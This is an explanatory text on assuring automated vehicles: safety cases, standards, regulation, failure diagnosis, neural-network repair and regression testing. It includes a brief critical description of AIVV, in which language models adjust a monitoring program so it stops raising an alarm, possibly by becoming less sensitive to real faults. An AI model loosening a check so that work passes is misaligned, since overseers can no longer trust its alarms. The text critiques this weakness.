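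An example with invented numbers shows how much evidence this takes. Suppose heavy snow begins on one trip in 1,000, the truck fails to detect 2% of these snowfalls, and 1% of the manoeuvres it begins in response fail. In a million trips, the truck would miss 20 of the 1,000 snowfalls and fail to complete about 10 of the 980 manoeuvres it begins. So about 30 trips per million would leave a truck in heavy snow without the intended protection.

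By the rule of 3/n, the developer would need 150 snowfalls without a miss to support the claim that the truck overlooks fewer than 2% of them. A winter with 40 snowfalls, all detected, supports only a claim that it overlooks fewer than about 7.5%. Even that assumes the snowfalls are independent, so twenty trucks' records of the same storm can't be counted as twenty snowfalls.

Loba and colleagues propose tracking the share of snowfalls that the truck fails to detect after deployment. This share is a *safety performance indicator*, a measurement that shows when a claim in the safety case may no longer hold. The truck cannot count the snowfalls it misses, so the developer needs another source of data, such as weather stations along the route.

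### Gaps in the argument

Loba and colleagues start from a general template that contains G1.1 and G1.2 but not G1.3. A truck could therefore satisfy the whole template if it recognised the snow perfectly but kept driving. Loba and colleagues add the missing claim for their trucks and argue that the template should also be corrected when such a gap is found, so that later projects do not have the same gap. Writing an argument down is useful because a missing step is easier to notice in a short list of claims than in thousands of pages of test reports.

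The corrected argument still does not establish that a truck standing beside a motorway in heavy snow is reasonably safe. Loba and colleagues suggest measuring how many manoeuvres end in the minimal risk condition, but if that condition only means standing still on the hard shoulder, a truck that other drivers cannot see would also count as a success. The argument needs a further claim about where the truck stops and how visible it is.

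False alarms also matter. If the truck wrongly reports heavy snow on one snow-free trip in 1,000, it makes 999 needless stops in a million trips, slightly more than the 980 justified ones. For valet parking, the European Commission allows a car to continue if it seems to leave its ODD, for instance because of a brief positioning error, but then confirms that it is still inside. This makes sense in a car park at up to 30 km/h, but on a motorway, waiting for confirmation could mean driving for longer in snow that the truck cannot handle.

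### What the standards ask for

Three standards influence most safety cases for automated vehicles. They cover different sources of danger, so the braking car could violate one while satisfying another.

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, such as a failure of the computer that controls the brakes. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well people could control it. The rating determines how strict the development and testing must be.

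ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise when nothing has broken. For example, the detector in a car's automatic braking system may work as designed and still miss an obstacle in fog. Developers have to look for conditions that expose such limitations, reduce the risk and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

UL 4600 requires a safety case covering the whole autonomous product, including its maintenance and its use after release. It lists topics that the case must address and requires an independent assessment, but does not set a maximum crash rate or prescribe a particular road test. A developer can therefore use work done for the two ISO standards as evidence in a UL 4600 safety case.

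The standards also encourage different habits in writing the safety case. Hobbs and others, cited by Loba and colleagues, think companies can read ISO 26262 as treating the safety case as something to finish just before release, and UL 4600 as making it the basis of development. Loba and colleagues add that ISO 26262 does allow engineers to return to earlier steps. They think the habit of writing the safety case last is widespread in the car industry.

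### Who decides

Who has to be convinced depends on the country and the machine.

| | Cars in the United States | Cars in the European Union | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides before use | The manufacturer certifies its own vehicles | A national authority approves the vehicle type | An aviation authority certifies the design |
| What the decision covers | Compliance with federal safety standards | Compliance with technical requirements, including those for automated driving | Compliance with airworthiness requirements |
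| Main strength | New designs can reach the road quickly | Somebody outside the company examines the evidence first | The authority follows the design through its development |
| Main weakness | The regulator may learn of a problem only after an accident | The authority depends largely on the manufacturer's data | The process is slow, and authorities delegate some of it |

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, but NHTSA can investigate a vehicle after release and require a recall. Some states, including California, also require their own permits for driverless cars. The federal standards mainly cover equipment and crash protection, so a manufacturer can certify a car's brakes and airbags without showing a federal regulator that its software recognises pedestrians.

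Aviation shows why even a strict authority relies on argument as well as testing. Under guidance for large aircraft, a catastrophic failure condition should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. To support that rate with 95% confidence by testing alone, a single aircraft would have to fly for about 340,000 years without that failure. Authorities therefore also accept analyses of the design, evidence about redundant parts and records of how engineers developed the software.

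Approval authorities cannot check everything themselves. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration allows selected employees of manufacturers to confirm compliance on its behalf. Investigators of the two 737 MAX crashes criticised how this delegation had worked for MCAS, the software that forced the aircraft's nose down. So approval by a separate authority does not guarantee that anyone outside the manufacturer has examined each claim.

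### The rules in December 2026

In June 2026, the UN forum adopted the same rules under two international agreements that have different legal effects. Under the 1998 agreement, the rules became Global Technical Regulation No. 26, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The United States, Canada and China belong to this agreement, which does not require countries to accept each other's approvals. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

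The version under the 1958 agreement was not yet in force in December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July that the draft, provisionally numbered 185, would count as adopted unless more than one fifth of them objected within six months. CTV News reports 62 members, so 13 objections would stop it. The period ends in late January 2027, and the regulation would enter into force on the day of its adoption. When the forum voted, UN News expected this to take about a month.

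The rules require an automated system to drive at least as well as a competent human driver. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-fail tests. A fixed list of tests could not cover every operational design domain (ODD), and manufacturers could tune their cars to pass it. But a rule without fixed limits leaves more to the judgement of the authority that reads the safety case.

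This matters because approvals under the 1958 agreement are recognised across borders. Switzerland asked whether one provision on the powers of approval authorities also applied to countries that receive an approved vehicle. The British representative replied that it applied only to the authority granting the approval. If authorities differ in how critically they read a safety case, a manufacturer could apply to the most lenient one. A common interpretation would reduce this risk. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working party was still reviewing its guidance document in September 2026.

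EU law has allowed driverless vehicles for specific uses since 2022, but only up to 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year. The European Commission decided to lift the limit first for automated valet parking and issued technical requirements for it in March 2026. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026), published in June, then allowed manufacturers to seek approval for unlimited numbers of cars with this feature. Neither act lifts the limit for other driverless vehicles.

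A further EU proposal would make member states recognise each other's national authorisations for testing and deploying automated vehicles. Three committees of the European Parliament supported it by 105 votes to 39, with 21 abstentions. The full Parliament was expected to vote on its negotiating position in December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers back draft rules to boost electric cars and sharpen safety*. Approval would only open negotiations with the member states' governments, so developers cannot yet rely on the change.

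The United States voted for the UN rules, but its vote did not change American law. Under the 1998 agreement, a country that votes for a regulation must start its own process to consider adopting it, and may still decide against it. NHTSA had already asked the public to comment on the draft. American law also requires federal vehicle safety standards to be stated in objective terms, which is easier to do for a braking distance than for a judgement that a safety case is convincing. Until NHTSA or Congress resolves this, manufacturers continue to certify their own vehicles against standards that contain few requirements for how well software drives.

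### How Waymo judges a release

Where no outside authority approves the driving software, the developer's own criteria matter more. Waymo has published several papers on how it decides whether new software may drive its robotaxis. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), by Francesca Favarò and colleagues at the company, sets the goal as *absence of unreasonable risk*, which is also how the car industry's standards define safety. It divides hazards into three layers: the design of the vehicle and its systems, the way the vehicle drives, and the operation of the service. A failed sensor would belong to the first layer, a late decision to brake to the second, and a poorly handled breakdown to the third.

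*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), also from Waymo, describes how to judge a *release candidate*, a fixed version of the software that the company may install in its cars. Reviewers examine the candidate against several criteria, including collision avoidance, predicted collision risk, compliance with traffic rules and cybersecurity. They then assess the remaining risk and decide whether to approve the release.

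One overall injury rate would not be enough to decide whether to deploy. Suppose the current software is expected to cause one injury per million miles and the new version 0.8, but the new version brakes later for cyclists. The overall rate still improves because cyclists make up a small part of the traffic. A company that looked only at this rate would release the new version. With a separate criterion for avoiding collisions, reviewers would notice the problem and could return the software to the engineers or keep it away from streets with many cyclists.

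Waymo simulates conflicts that other road users cause and compares its software with a model of a human driver who is always attentive and unimpaired. Real drivers are sometimes tired, drunk or looking at a phone, so this is a stricter test than a comparison with average drivers. In 2022, the company reported that in reconstructions of fatal crashes, its software would have avoided 75% of the collisions and the model driver 62.5%. Both figures come from simulation, so the reality gap applies to them too.

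Waymo's published criteria make its decisions easier to criticise, but outsiders cannot reproduce those decisions because the papers explain the method without giving a complete set of numerical limits for a release. Waymo itself builds the software, produces most of the evidence and decides how much risk is reasonable. It has commercial reasons to release new versions and strong reasons to avoid a serious accident, and outsiders cannot see how it weighs these in a particular review.

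### The charge of confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases invite confirmation bias. Engineers who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to interpret unclear results in its favour. She recommended that they try to show it is unsafe instead.

The standard example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, completed it in 2005. The next year, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They left many hazards open or unclassified and missed the one that probably caused the fire, fuel reaching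 a hot pipe.

Loba and colleagues mention the Nimrod when they warn against collecting evidence before writing the argument, because the argument then tends to fit whatever evidence is available. They want developers to start the argument when they first design the system and revise it throughout development. For the truck, this would mean stating in advance that the developer needs 150 detected snowfalls. A team that had only 40 by the release date would then have to admit the shortfall or openly defend a weaker claim, instead of presenting the 40 as a success.

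Another response is independent assessment, which UL 4600 requires. An assessor who did not build the system has less reason to defend it and may ask about conditions the developers never considered. But according to Haddon-Cave, the Nimrod project's independent adviser, the defence technology company QinetiQ, supported the safety case without examining it properly. Independence helps only if assessors have enough time and expertise, see the unfavourable results, and can refuse approval without losing the client.

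*Assurance 2.0*, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, makes the search for objections part of the safety case. As Chen and colleagues describe it, developers add objections, called defeaters, to the argument and must answer each one or explicitly accept the remaining risk. For the truck, "snow covers the sensor" would stay listed beside the snowfall claim until somebody tested it or accepted the danger. A team can still weaken this safeguard by listing only objections it knows how to answer.

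The method also draws on *confirmation theory*, which asks how strongly evidence favours a claim over its opposite. One simple measure is the likelihood ratio:

P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

Suppose the truck overlooks either 1% or 10% of snowfalls. The probability that it detects 40 independent snowfalls in a row is 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%, in the first case and 0.9⁴⁰, or 1.5%, in the second. Detecting all 40 is therefore about 45 times as likely if the truck overlooks only 1%. A million kilometres without an accident in summer would be equally likely in both cases, so they would not support the claim about snow, even though they would look more impressive in a report.

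This calculation shows when evidence is irrelevant, but only for the possibilities that somebody compares. If the truck detects dry snow well and wet snow badly, and all 40 snowfalls were dry, the ratio of 45 is misleading. Assurance 2.0 aims for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible new information would reverse the judgement. Developers cannot easily know that they have reached this point, because the most dangerous objection may be one that nobody has raised.

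Chen and colleagues, at the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve, try to make such omissions less likely with a template. It divides the work into requirements, verification and validation, and the period after deployment. In each phase, developers consider people, machines, methods, materials, measurements and the environment. The environment heading might prompt them to think of fog or wet snow, but they still have to work out which weather matters. Chen and colleagues list confirmation bias and the practical handling of defeaters among the unsolved problems of Assurance 2.0.

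## Repairing a failure and checking the repair

Once the braking car's developer adds fog to the simulator, the car starts to fail. In one run at dusk, a broken-down van stands in the car's lane, a lorry waits on the verge and two cars approach from the other direction. The detector misses the van in fourteen pictures in a row and first finds it when it is 19 m away. The car covers another 7.5 m before its brakes act, and it hits the van at 8 m/s.

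Engineers have to reproduce this counterexample, find its cause, choose a remedy and show that the remedy works without breaking anything else. They can reuse the searches, estimates and proofs used for approval, but diagnosis needs its own methods. Researchers have studied diagnosis far less than the search for failures. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shaw, Pennada and colleagues, 2026) found only 15 papers that met its criteria.

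### Reproducing and reducing the failure

Engineers first rerun the same version of the software in the same scenario. If the simulator allows it, they also reuse the random seed, so that the detector fails on the same images. With a new seed, a car that meets an obstacle in fog hits it only 31% of the time, so one safe run is weak evidence that the failure is gone. Even eight safe runs in a row would happen about 5% of the time with unchanged software.

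The next step is to remove whatever played no part in the failure. In *delta debugging*, engineers repeat a failed test with parts left out and keep each omission if the test still fails. Here, they remove the two oncoming cars and the lorry and change dusk to noon, and the car still hits the van. When they remove the fog, the car stops, so the reduced test contains only the van and the fog. It is quicker to run and easier to understand. Because the misses are partly random, the engineers need several runs for each omission.

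Developers can also shorten the test. Shaw and colleagues describe ACAV, a tool that cuts accident recordings down to the moments that contributed to the accident. Another method saves the software's internal state at the moment of failure, so a developer can step through the few relevant computing cycles.

### Finding the cause

Driving software usually consists of modules for perception, localisation, planning and control, which exchange messages. Each module may run hundreds or thousands of times in one scenario, so engineers want to know which module failed and when. A common method is to replace one output with a correct one and rerun the scenario. Suppose a car hits a van in simulation. If the car stops when the simulator replaces the detector's output with the van's true position, but still crashes when given its own true position instead, the detector is the likely source of the failure.

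*Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024) presents a tool that automates this search and narrows it to a single message. On real bugs, the tool reduced the number of messages a developer had to examine by at least 98.5%. That figure is less impressive than it sounds because, when the tool picks the right message, the score is 1 − 1/M, where M is the number of messages in the recording, and so depends only on the recording's length. A recording of 67 messages is enough for 98.5%. The tool picked the wrong message for one planted fault in the control module.

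After an accident on the road, engineers may have a recording but no simulation that reproduces it. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) proposes a method for heavy vehicles that ranks possible causes from the recording alone. Without a simulation, however, engineers cannot test a suspected cause by removing it and rerunning the accident.

Even a successful rerun shows only one change that would have prevented the collision. If the planner had limited the car to 13 m/s in fog, the car would have stopped about 3 m short of the van despite the same fourteen misses. Engineers therefore have to decide which part of the system should have dealt with the fog.

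### Four causes and their remedies

The fault behind a failure may lie in the specification, the model of the environment or the way people used the car, rather than in a broken component.

| Cause | Example | Remedy | What to check again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty component | The detector misses a van in clear daylight | Repair or replace the detector | The detector, and the car as a whole |
| Missing requirement | The car stops for a dummy one metre tall but not for a toddler | Add smaller children to the specification | Every test that the car passed under the old specification |
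| Wrong environment model | The simulated brakes slow the car at 7.5 m/s², the real ones at 7 | Correct the simulator | Every result that depended on the brakes, including passes |
| Operation outside the ODD | A car designed for dry roads drives onto a wet one | Make the car recognise the limit and stop in time | How reliably it recognises the limit |

A wrong diagnosis can leave the danger in place. If engineers retrain the detector on data showing the toddler who was hit but leave the specification unchanged, the next version may again ignore small children and still pass every test.

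The collision with the van has more than one cause. Nobody excluded fog from the ODD, so the detector should have worked in fog. The developer's estimate of the collision rate also assumed that the detector's misses were independent of each other, which was a mistake in the environment model. The engineers have to correct that estimate whatever they do about the detector. They could also exclude fog, but the car would then need a way to recognise it.

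### From one collision to a family of tests

A repair that prevents only the collision with this van at this spot is of little use. Engineers want related tests in which the same cause produces a failure under different circumstances, such as with a fallen tree instead of a van, or on a bend. If the car hits the tree because it took the bend too fast, engineers learn nothing from the test about failures caused by fog.

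Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Bug2Scenario*, generate such variants with the help of a language model. Their method has four steps.

1. The model examines the scenario and the record of the failed run, and proposes an explanation. The program turns this into a *root-cause pattern*, which lists the objects involved, how they interacted, the resulting failure and the conditions that every variant must keep.
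2. The model suggests changes to other road users, the route or the weather that respect those conditions.
3. Fixed rules convert each suggestion into a file for the simulator and reject impossible ones, such as a vehicle placed off the road.
4. The simulator runs the variant, and people compare the video and other records with the original pattern.

For the van, the pattern would require fog and an obstacle in the lane that the van detects too late to stop. The time of day and the kind of obstacle could vary.

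Cao and colleagues started from 30 failures of Autoware, an open-source driving system. For each failure, six language models each produced one variant from the root-cause pattern and another from only a summary of the scenario and a label such as "collision".

| Result | With the root-cause pattern | With the label only |
|---|---|---|
| Variants | 180 | 180 |
| Clearly the same cause | 65 (36.1%) | 53 (29.4%) |
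| Clearly or partly the same cause | 99 (55.0%) | 80 (44.4%) |

If the two methods were equally good, a difference as large as the one in the second row would arise by chance about 10% of the time (p = 0.104), and one as large as that in the last row about 1% of the time (p = 0.011). Both calculations treat the 180 pairs as independent, but the pairs come from only 30 failures, so the evidence is probably weaker than it appears. For failures that involved a collision, the pattern did slightly worse on the stricter measure (11.1% against 15.3%).

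For nine of the 30 failures, no model produced a variant that clearly had the same cause. Cao and colleagues gave one of the models the results of the earlier attempts and let it try again for up to four more rounds. It succeeded for three of the nine. The last two rounds produced 72 variants but no further successes.

At these rates, a team would have to review nearly three variants to get one usable test. That may still take less work than writing each test by hand, but Cao and colleagues did not compare the two. They suggest rerunning the family after an update to see whether the cause of the failure persists. They measured how well the variants kept the cause, but did not try them on a repaired version of Autoware.

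### Retraining on counterexamples

The most obvious remedy for a detector that fails in fog is to train it on more pictures of fog, including those in which it failed. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, took a similar approach with an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway by following the centre line in camera images. They searched for conditions in which the aircraft strayed from the line, sorted the failures by kind and confirmed their causes with targeted tests. They then used these findings to retrain the network, which eliminated several kinds of failure and improved overall performance.

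Retraining alone gives no guarantees, because it can change how a network responds to any input. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) therefore sets two conditions for a successful repair. The measured violation must fall below a chosen limit, and accuracy on ordinary data must not fall by more than a chosen tolerance. Because the second condition uses average accuracy, a repaired detector can meet it even if it has become worse at recognising cyclists.

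### Repairs with a proof

A *provable repair* comes with a mathematical guarantee for a stated set of inputs. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) defines the task as deciding whether changing at most k of a network's parameters can make every input in a region A produce an output in a permitted set B. The number of changes is limited because a patch should be small enough that the rest of the safety case still holds.

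The region A may be tiny. *WARP* (2026), which repairs transformers that classify text, guarantees the right answer for each example used in the repair and for inputs within a calculated distance of that example. A similar guarantee for the detector would cover the fourteen pictures of the van and others almost identical to them, but probably not pictures from the next foggy morning.

A controller is harder to repair than a classifier because its actions affect the situations it faces next. If the car is 10 m from the van at 15 m/s, even full braking comes too late, so correcting only the last action before the crash can't prevent it. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) propose ReachECO, a method that also looks for earlier corrections. It works on controllers that divide the possible states into cells and choose one action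 for each cell. If reachability analysis cannot rule out an unsafe state, ReachECO looks for a safer action for the cell that led there. If there is none, it goes back a step and tries again.

The controller acts exactly as before outside the patched cells. But a new action can take the car into states it never reached before, where the old actions may be dangerous. ReachECO therefore repeats the analysis from the earliest step the change affects. If it certifies a repaired controller, no run the model allows from the stated starting conditions can reach an unsafe state within the period covered. It may also stop without an answer.

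In one benchmark, a controller for a simulated car completed 1,000 runs without a failure. By the rule of 3/n, this supports a failure rate below 0.3%. The analysis still could not rule out an unsafe state after three steps. The suspected failure may have been a false alarm or too rare to appear in 1,000 runs. ReachECO changed the action in 39 cells in 42 seconds and could then certify the controller.

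Kresse and colleagues also compared ReachECO, their patching method, with retraining on an adaptive cruise controller. When both methods were given the same information about which states make a crash unavoidable, ReachECO changed about 8% of the controller's behaviour and retraining changed about 97%. Both produced a certified controller. Another retraining method, which was given only the definition of a crash, never produced a controller that was safe in every test run. All the benchmarks involve systems with few variables, far fewer than a camera-based detector handles.

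### Added rules and guards

Engineers can also leave the faulty component alone and add a rule that limits the damage. The braking car could slow to 8 m/s whenever it recognises fog. At that speed it needs 8.6 m to stop and covers only 0.8 m between pictures, so it hits an obstacle only after 40 successive misses. If it misses the obstacle in nine of ten pictures, that happens in about 1.5% of encounters in fog, compared with 31% at full speed and 0.05% at 5 m/s.

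Such a *guard* is easy to understand and test, but it works only when the car recognises the condition that should trigger it. If the car fails to recognise fog in one encounter out of ten, the collision rate with an 8 m/s limit is 4.5% instead of 1.5%. The calculation also assumes that misses within fog are independent of each other. If fog instead hides the van until the car is 5 m away, an 8 m/s limit will not prevent the collision.

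Sometimes the rules already exist but apply in the wrong order. Shaw and colleagues describe a method that repairs conflicts between functions such as lane keeping and pedestrian avoidance by searching for a better order of priority.

A guard can also come with a proof. In one version of ReachECO for cruise control, the only correction allowed is full braking, so the patch amounts to a rule for when to brake. This version repaired and certified all five controllers in about 19 seconds each. The model assumes that the car ahead keeps a constant speed, so the proof does not cover cases where that car brakes.

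### Why the repair tests cannot confirm the repair

Suppose the engineers retrain the detector and put the car through the scenario with the van and fog eight times. If the new detector were no better than the old one, the car would have about a 5% chance of passing all eight runs, so eight passes seem to be reasonable evidence of an improvement. But if the engineers train twenty versions, none better than the original, the chance that at least one passes all eight is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The eight passes of the version they pick are then very little evidence of an improvement, because they picked it for having passed.

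The problem is worse when the tests also supply the training data. A network can learn to recognise these particular pictures of a van without getting better at recognising vans in fog. Shaw and colleagues warn of the same danger in automated repair of ordinary code, where a patch can pass the test suite but cause new faults elsewhere.

*AIVV* (Kwon, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a program monitors an underwater vehicle and raises an alarm when a measurement differs too much from its prediction. Three language models then vote on whether the alarm is genuine. If they vote that it is false, another model adjusts a copy of the monitoring program, and the copy replaces the original if it no longer raises an alarm on the same measurement. One permitted adjustment is to tolerate larger differences, so a copy could pass because it has become less sensitive to everything,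 including real faults. Adjusting a copy protects the running program from failed adjustments, but a proper check would also need measurements from known faults that were not used to make the adjustment.

Engineers need to confirm a repair with tests they did not use to make or choose it. They can hold back some members of the test family, after checking that each one makes the old version fail, to see whether the repair works beyond the examples used to make it. Because these tests all derive from one collision, the engineers also need encounters drawn at random from the fog the car will meet. If the car completes 300 new encounters of this kind without a collision, they can be 95% confident that its collision rate in fog is below 1%. If fog is present in one encounter out of a thousand, collisions in fog would then occur in at most 1 in 100,000 of all encounters, compared with 3 in 10,000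 before the repair.

If one of the 300 runs ends in a collision and the engineers use it to improve the detector, they need a new set of independent tests for the next check, so each failed repair uses up one set.

### What else a change affects

Ullrich and colleagues would have developers repeat the whole development loop after a deficiency in service. *Change-impact analysis* tries to justify repeating less. Engineers trace which parts of the system, tests and claims depend on the part that changed, and re-examine those. For a retrained detector, the result might look like this:

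| Earlier evidence | After retraining the detector |
|---|---|
| Measurements of the brakes on a dry road | Still valid |
| Proof that the car stops if it detects the obstacle at 40 m | Still valid if the delay is at most 0.5 s |
| Measurement of the delay | Repeat if the new network needs more computing time |
| Miss rates in clear weather and in fog | Repeat |
| Collision rate of the whole car | Repeat |

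The delay is easy to overlook because nobody meant to change it. If the new network takes an extra 0.1 s, a car moving at 15 m/s travels another 1.5 m before it brakes. Driving software has many such connections between components. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* cites a study of 221 bugs in robot software, which found that failures often involve several components even when the fix changes only one file.

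Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Scenario-Based Test Reduction and Prioritization for Multi-Module Autonomous Driving Systems*, used a simple form of impact analysis to shorten the replay of recorded drives. Their program describes each moment of a recording by features such as pedestrians and traffic lights. If only one module has changed, the program keeps only the features in messages that module receives or sends. It then shortens long stretches in which nothing relevant changes and removes repeated scenes. On Apollo, this cut the recordings by over 34%, and the shortened versions still revealed 99% of the planted faults found with the full recordings.

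These replays compare the new module's output with the old one's. After a repair, some differences are intended, since the detector should now report a van where it used to report nothing. Somebody has to separate the intended differences from the unwanted ones.

### Choosing and ordering regression tests

Manufacturers often send software updates to cars wirelessly, and owners may install some and skip others. In *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates*, Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues (2026) studied how to test such updates when there is no time to run every test. They simulated seven kinds of vehicle in 22 driving scenarios, with software for adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. The original software passed the suite of 224 tests, which took 59 hours to run.

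They then created two updates for cruise control and three for lane keeping. With the originals, that makes three versions of cruise control and four of lane keeping, which can be combined into eleven configurations besides the original one. Testing all eleven with the full suite would take about 27 days. The experiments covered the five updates one at a time and left out the six configurations that update both components.

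Bombarda and colleagues' method, CRISP, reuses the robustness values from before the update and starts with the tests that came closest to a violation. They compared it with a random order and with an established method, AP-DISC, which starts with the tests whose output signals jumped most abruptly. The next table shows how many tests each method ran to find the first failure.

| Update | Tests that fail | CRISP | AP-DISC | Random order |
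|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control uses only 10% of its braking force | 46 of 133 | 3 | 2 | 3.2 |
| Cruise control keeps a distance of 10 m instead of 20 m and brakes less hard | 23 of 133 | 9 | 3 | 2.8 |
| Lane keeping uses only 10% of its steering range | 33 of 91 | 1 | 1 | 4.8 |
| Lane keeping plans 7 steps ahead instead of 30 | 25 of 91 | 1 | 1 | 2.6 |
| Lane keeping receives a tenth of the road's real curvature | 7 of 91 | 1 | 1 | 13.2 |

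AP-DISC found the first failure soonest, after 1.6 tests on average, compared with 3.0 for CRISP. CRISP did better on a measure of how early the failing tests come overall. It averaged 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.69 for AP-DISC and 0.49 for random order. A developer who will reject an update after a single failure would prefer AP-DISC, and one who wants a full list of failures to repair would prefer CRISP. Neither ordering saves time on an update without faults, because the developer still has to run every test to confirm there are none.

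To save time on those updates as well, CRISP can leave tests out. If all seven vehicles had similar robustness in a scenario before the update, it tests only the vehicle that came closest to a violation and assumes that the others would give the same result. A threshold sets how similar they must be. With the loosest setting, the method missed 7 of the 46 failures caused by the first update in the table, 1 of 23 for the second, 6 of 33 for the third, 17 of 25 for the fourth and none of the 7 for the last. Stricter settings avoided all misses for the cruise-control updates, but engineers would have to run the omitted tests to find out which setting is safe.

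The reported savings were at most 4 of 15 hours for cruise control and 3 of 9.5 hours for lane keeping. These times are hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. The two totals add up to 24.5 hours, much less than 59, and running one vehicle out of seven should save far more than a third of the time. The counts of missed failures are therefore more informative.

Robustness values measured before an update stop being useful when the update changes how the system behaves near its limits. The second update halved the distance that cruise control keeps, and running the tests in random order then found a failure sooner than CRISP did. All five updates were severe, making 8% to 36% of the relevant tests fail, and CRISP would have exposed each of them even with the loosest setting. A real repair is more likely to break one test in a hundred, and the study provides little evidence that CRISP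 would find such a failure.

### When an old proof still holds

After changing a system, engineers can sometimes adapt an old proof instead of starting again. *Incremental verification* does this for neural networks. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) relates the idea to software verification, where tools reuse partial results from one version of a program to the next.

The toy network used earlier to explain branch and bound adds ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). The verifier proved that its output never exceeds 1.5 for x between −1 and 1 by splitting the range at zero. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) keeps such splits and tries them first on an updated network of the same architecture. Here are three possible updates:

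| Updated network | Limits on the output when split at zero | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | 1 on the left, 1.2 on the right | The old split proves the claim |
| 0.8 × ReLU(x + 0.8) + ReLU(−x) | 1.64 on the left, 1.44 on the right | The left half needs another split, at −0.8, which proves the claim |
| 1.6 × ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | 1 on the left, 1.6 on the right | The claim is false, because x = 1 gives 1.6 |

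In the second case, the verifier keeps its result for the right half and works only on the left. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) similarly reuses old proofs branch by branch. If a change substantially alters the network's behaviour, many branches have to be proved again, and the old proof may save little work. Engineers therefore have a reason to prefer a patch in 39 cells to retraining that alters nearly everything.

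They can also prepare for updates by proving a claim for a whole range of weights. In the toy network, the split at zero proves the claim whenever both output weights are between 0 and 1.5, so changing one to 1.2 requires no new proof. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) uses such ranges for larger networks. A wider range allows bigger updates but makes the bounds looser, so the proof may fail. When an update changes only the last layer, the method can reuse its calculations for the earlier layers.

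An old proof does not carry over if engineers make the claim stricter or allow inputs that the proof did not cover. If they change the architecture, they generally have to start again. A detector that was too large to verify has no old proof to reuse, so they have to rely on fresh tests.

A proof can also fail after a change even though the system is still safe. Suppose new brake pads slow the car at 6.5 m/s² instead of 7. The old proof relied on m = g − v²/14 staying constant during braking, but with the new pads m shrinks. The quantity g − v²/13 does stay constant, and it is at least 15.2 m when braking begins, so the car still stops in time. The engineers only have to correct the proof.

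*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) automates this kind of correction for controllers whose safety proof depends on a *barrier certificate*, a function that separates the states the system can reach from the unsafe ones. When the certificate is itself a neural network, the method first adjusts only the certificate's last layer and leaves the controller unchanged. Finding the new weights is a linear optimisation problem, which computers solve efficiently. This step succeeds exactly when some last-layer weights within a set size limit satisfy all the safety conditions. If no such weights exist, the controller may still be safe, but engineers need either a different certificate to prove it or a different controller.

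## Widening the operating conditions

A repair leaves the car's permitted conditions as they were, but a developer may also want to widen those conditions without changing the car, for instance by letting it drive faster or in the rain. Nearly all the evidence about its brakes and detector, however, comes from slower driving on dry roads.

### What an expansion changes

Shakeri treats an ODD as a set of combinations of attributes, so an *ODD expansion* replaces that set with a larger one that contains it. This definition captures the new situations but not the change in the operational profile, which gives the frequency of each situation. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) therefore describes operating conditions as a probability distribution over scenarios. Conditions can then change even when the set stays the same, for example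 when winter turns to summer in a city.

An expansion usually changes both the set of situations the system meets and how often it meets each one. In the weighted sum that gives the overall failure rate, it therefore adds new terms and changes the weights of the old ones. The failure rate within the old conditions can also change from what earlier tests measured. Suppose the operator used to send its cars to the depot whenever it rained and kept them there until noon the next day. Once the cars may drive on wet roads, they stay out, and they also drive on the dry but foggy mornings after the rain. If fog's share of the dry-road encounters rises from 1 to 3 in 1,000, the collision rate on dry roads triples, from about 3 to about 9 in 10,000, even though the car performs no worse in any single situation.

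### Two changes that pass separately and fail together

The braking car's developer wants to raise the top speed from 15 to 20 m/s, a small step compared with Waymo's move from city streets to freeways. The developer also wants to allow wet roads, where the car slows at 4 m/s² instead of 7. The car still detects obstacles at 40 m and still takes half a second to react. The formula for the stopping distance gives these results:

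| Speed and road | Stopping distance | Distance to spare | Successive missed pictures that cause a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s, dry | 23.6 m | 16.4 m | 11 |
| 20 m/s, dry | 38.6 m | 1.4 m | 1 |
| 15 m/s, wet | 35.6 m | 4.4 m | 3 |
| 20 m/s, wet | 60.0 m | None | 0 |

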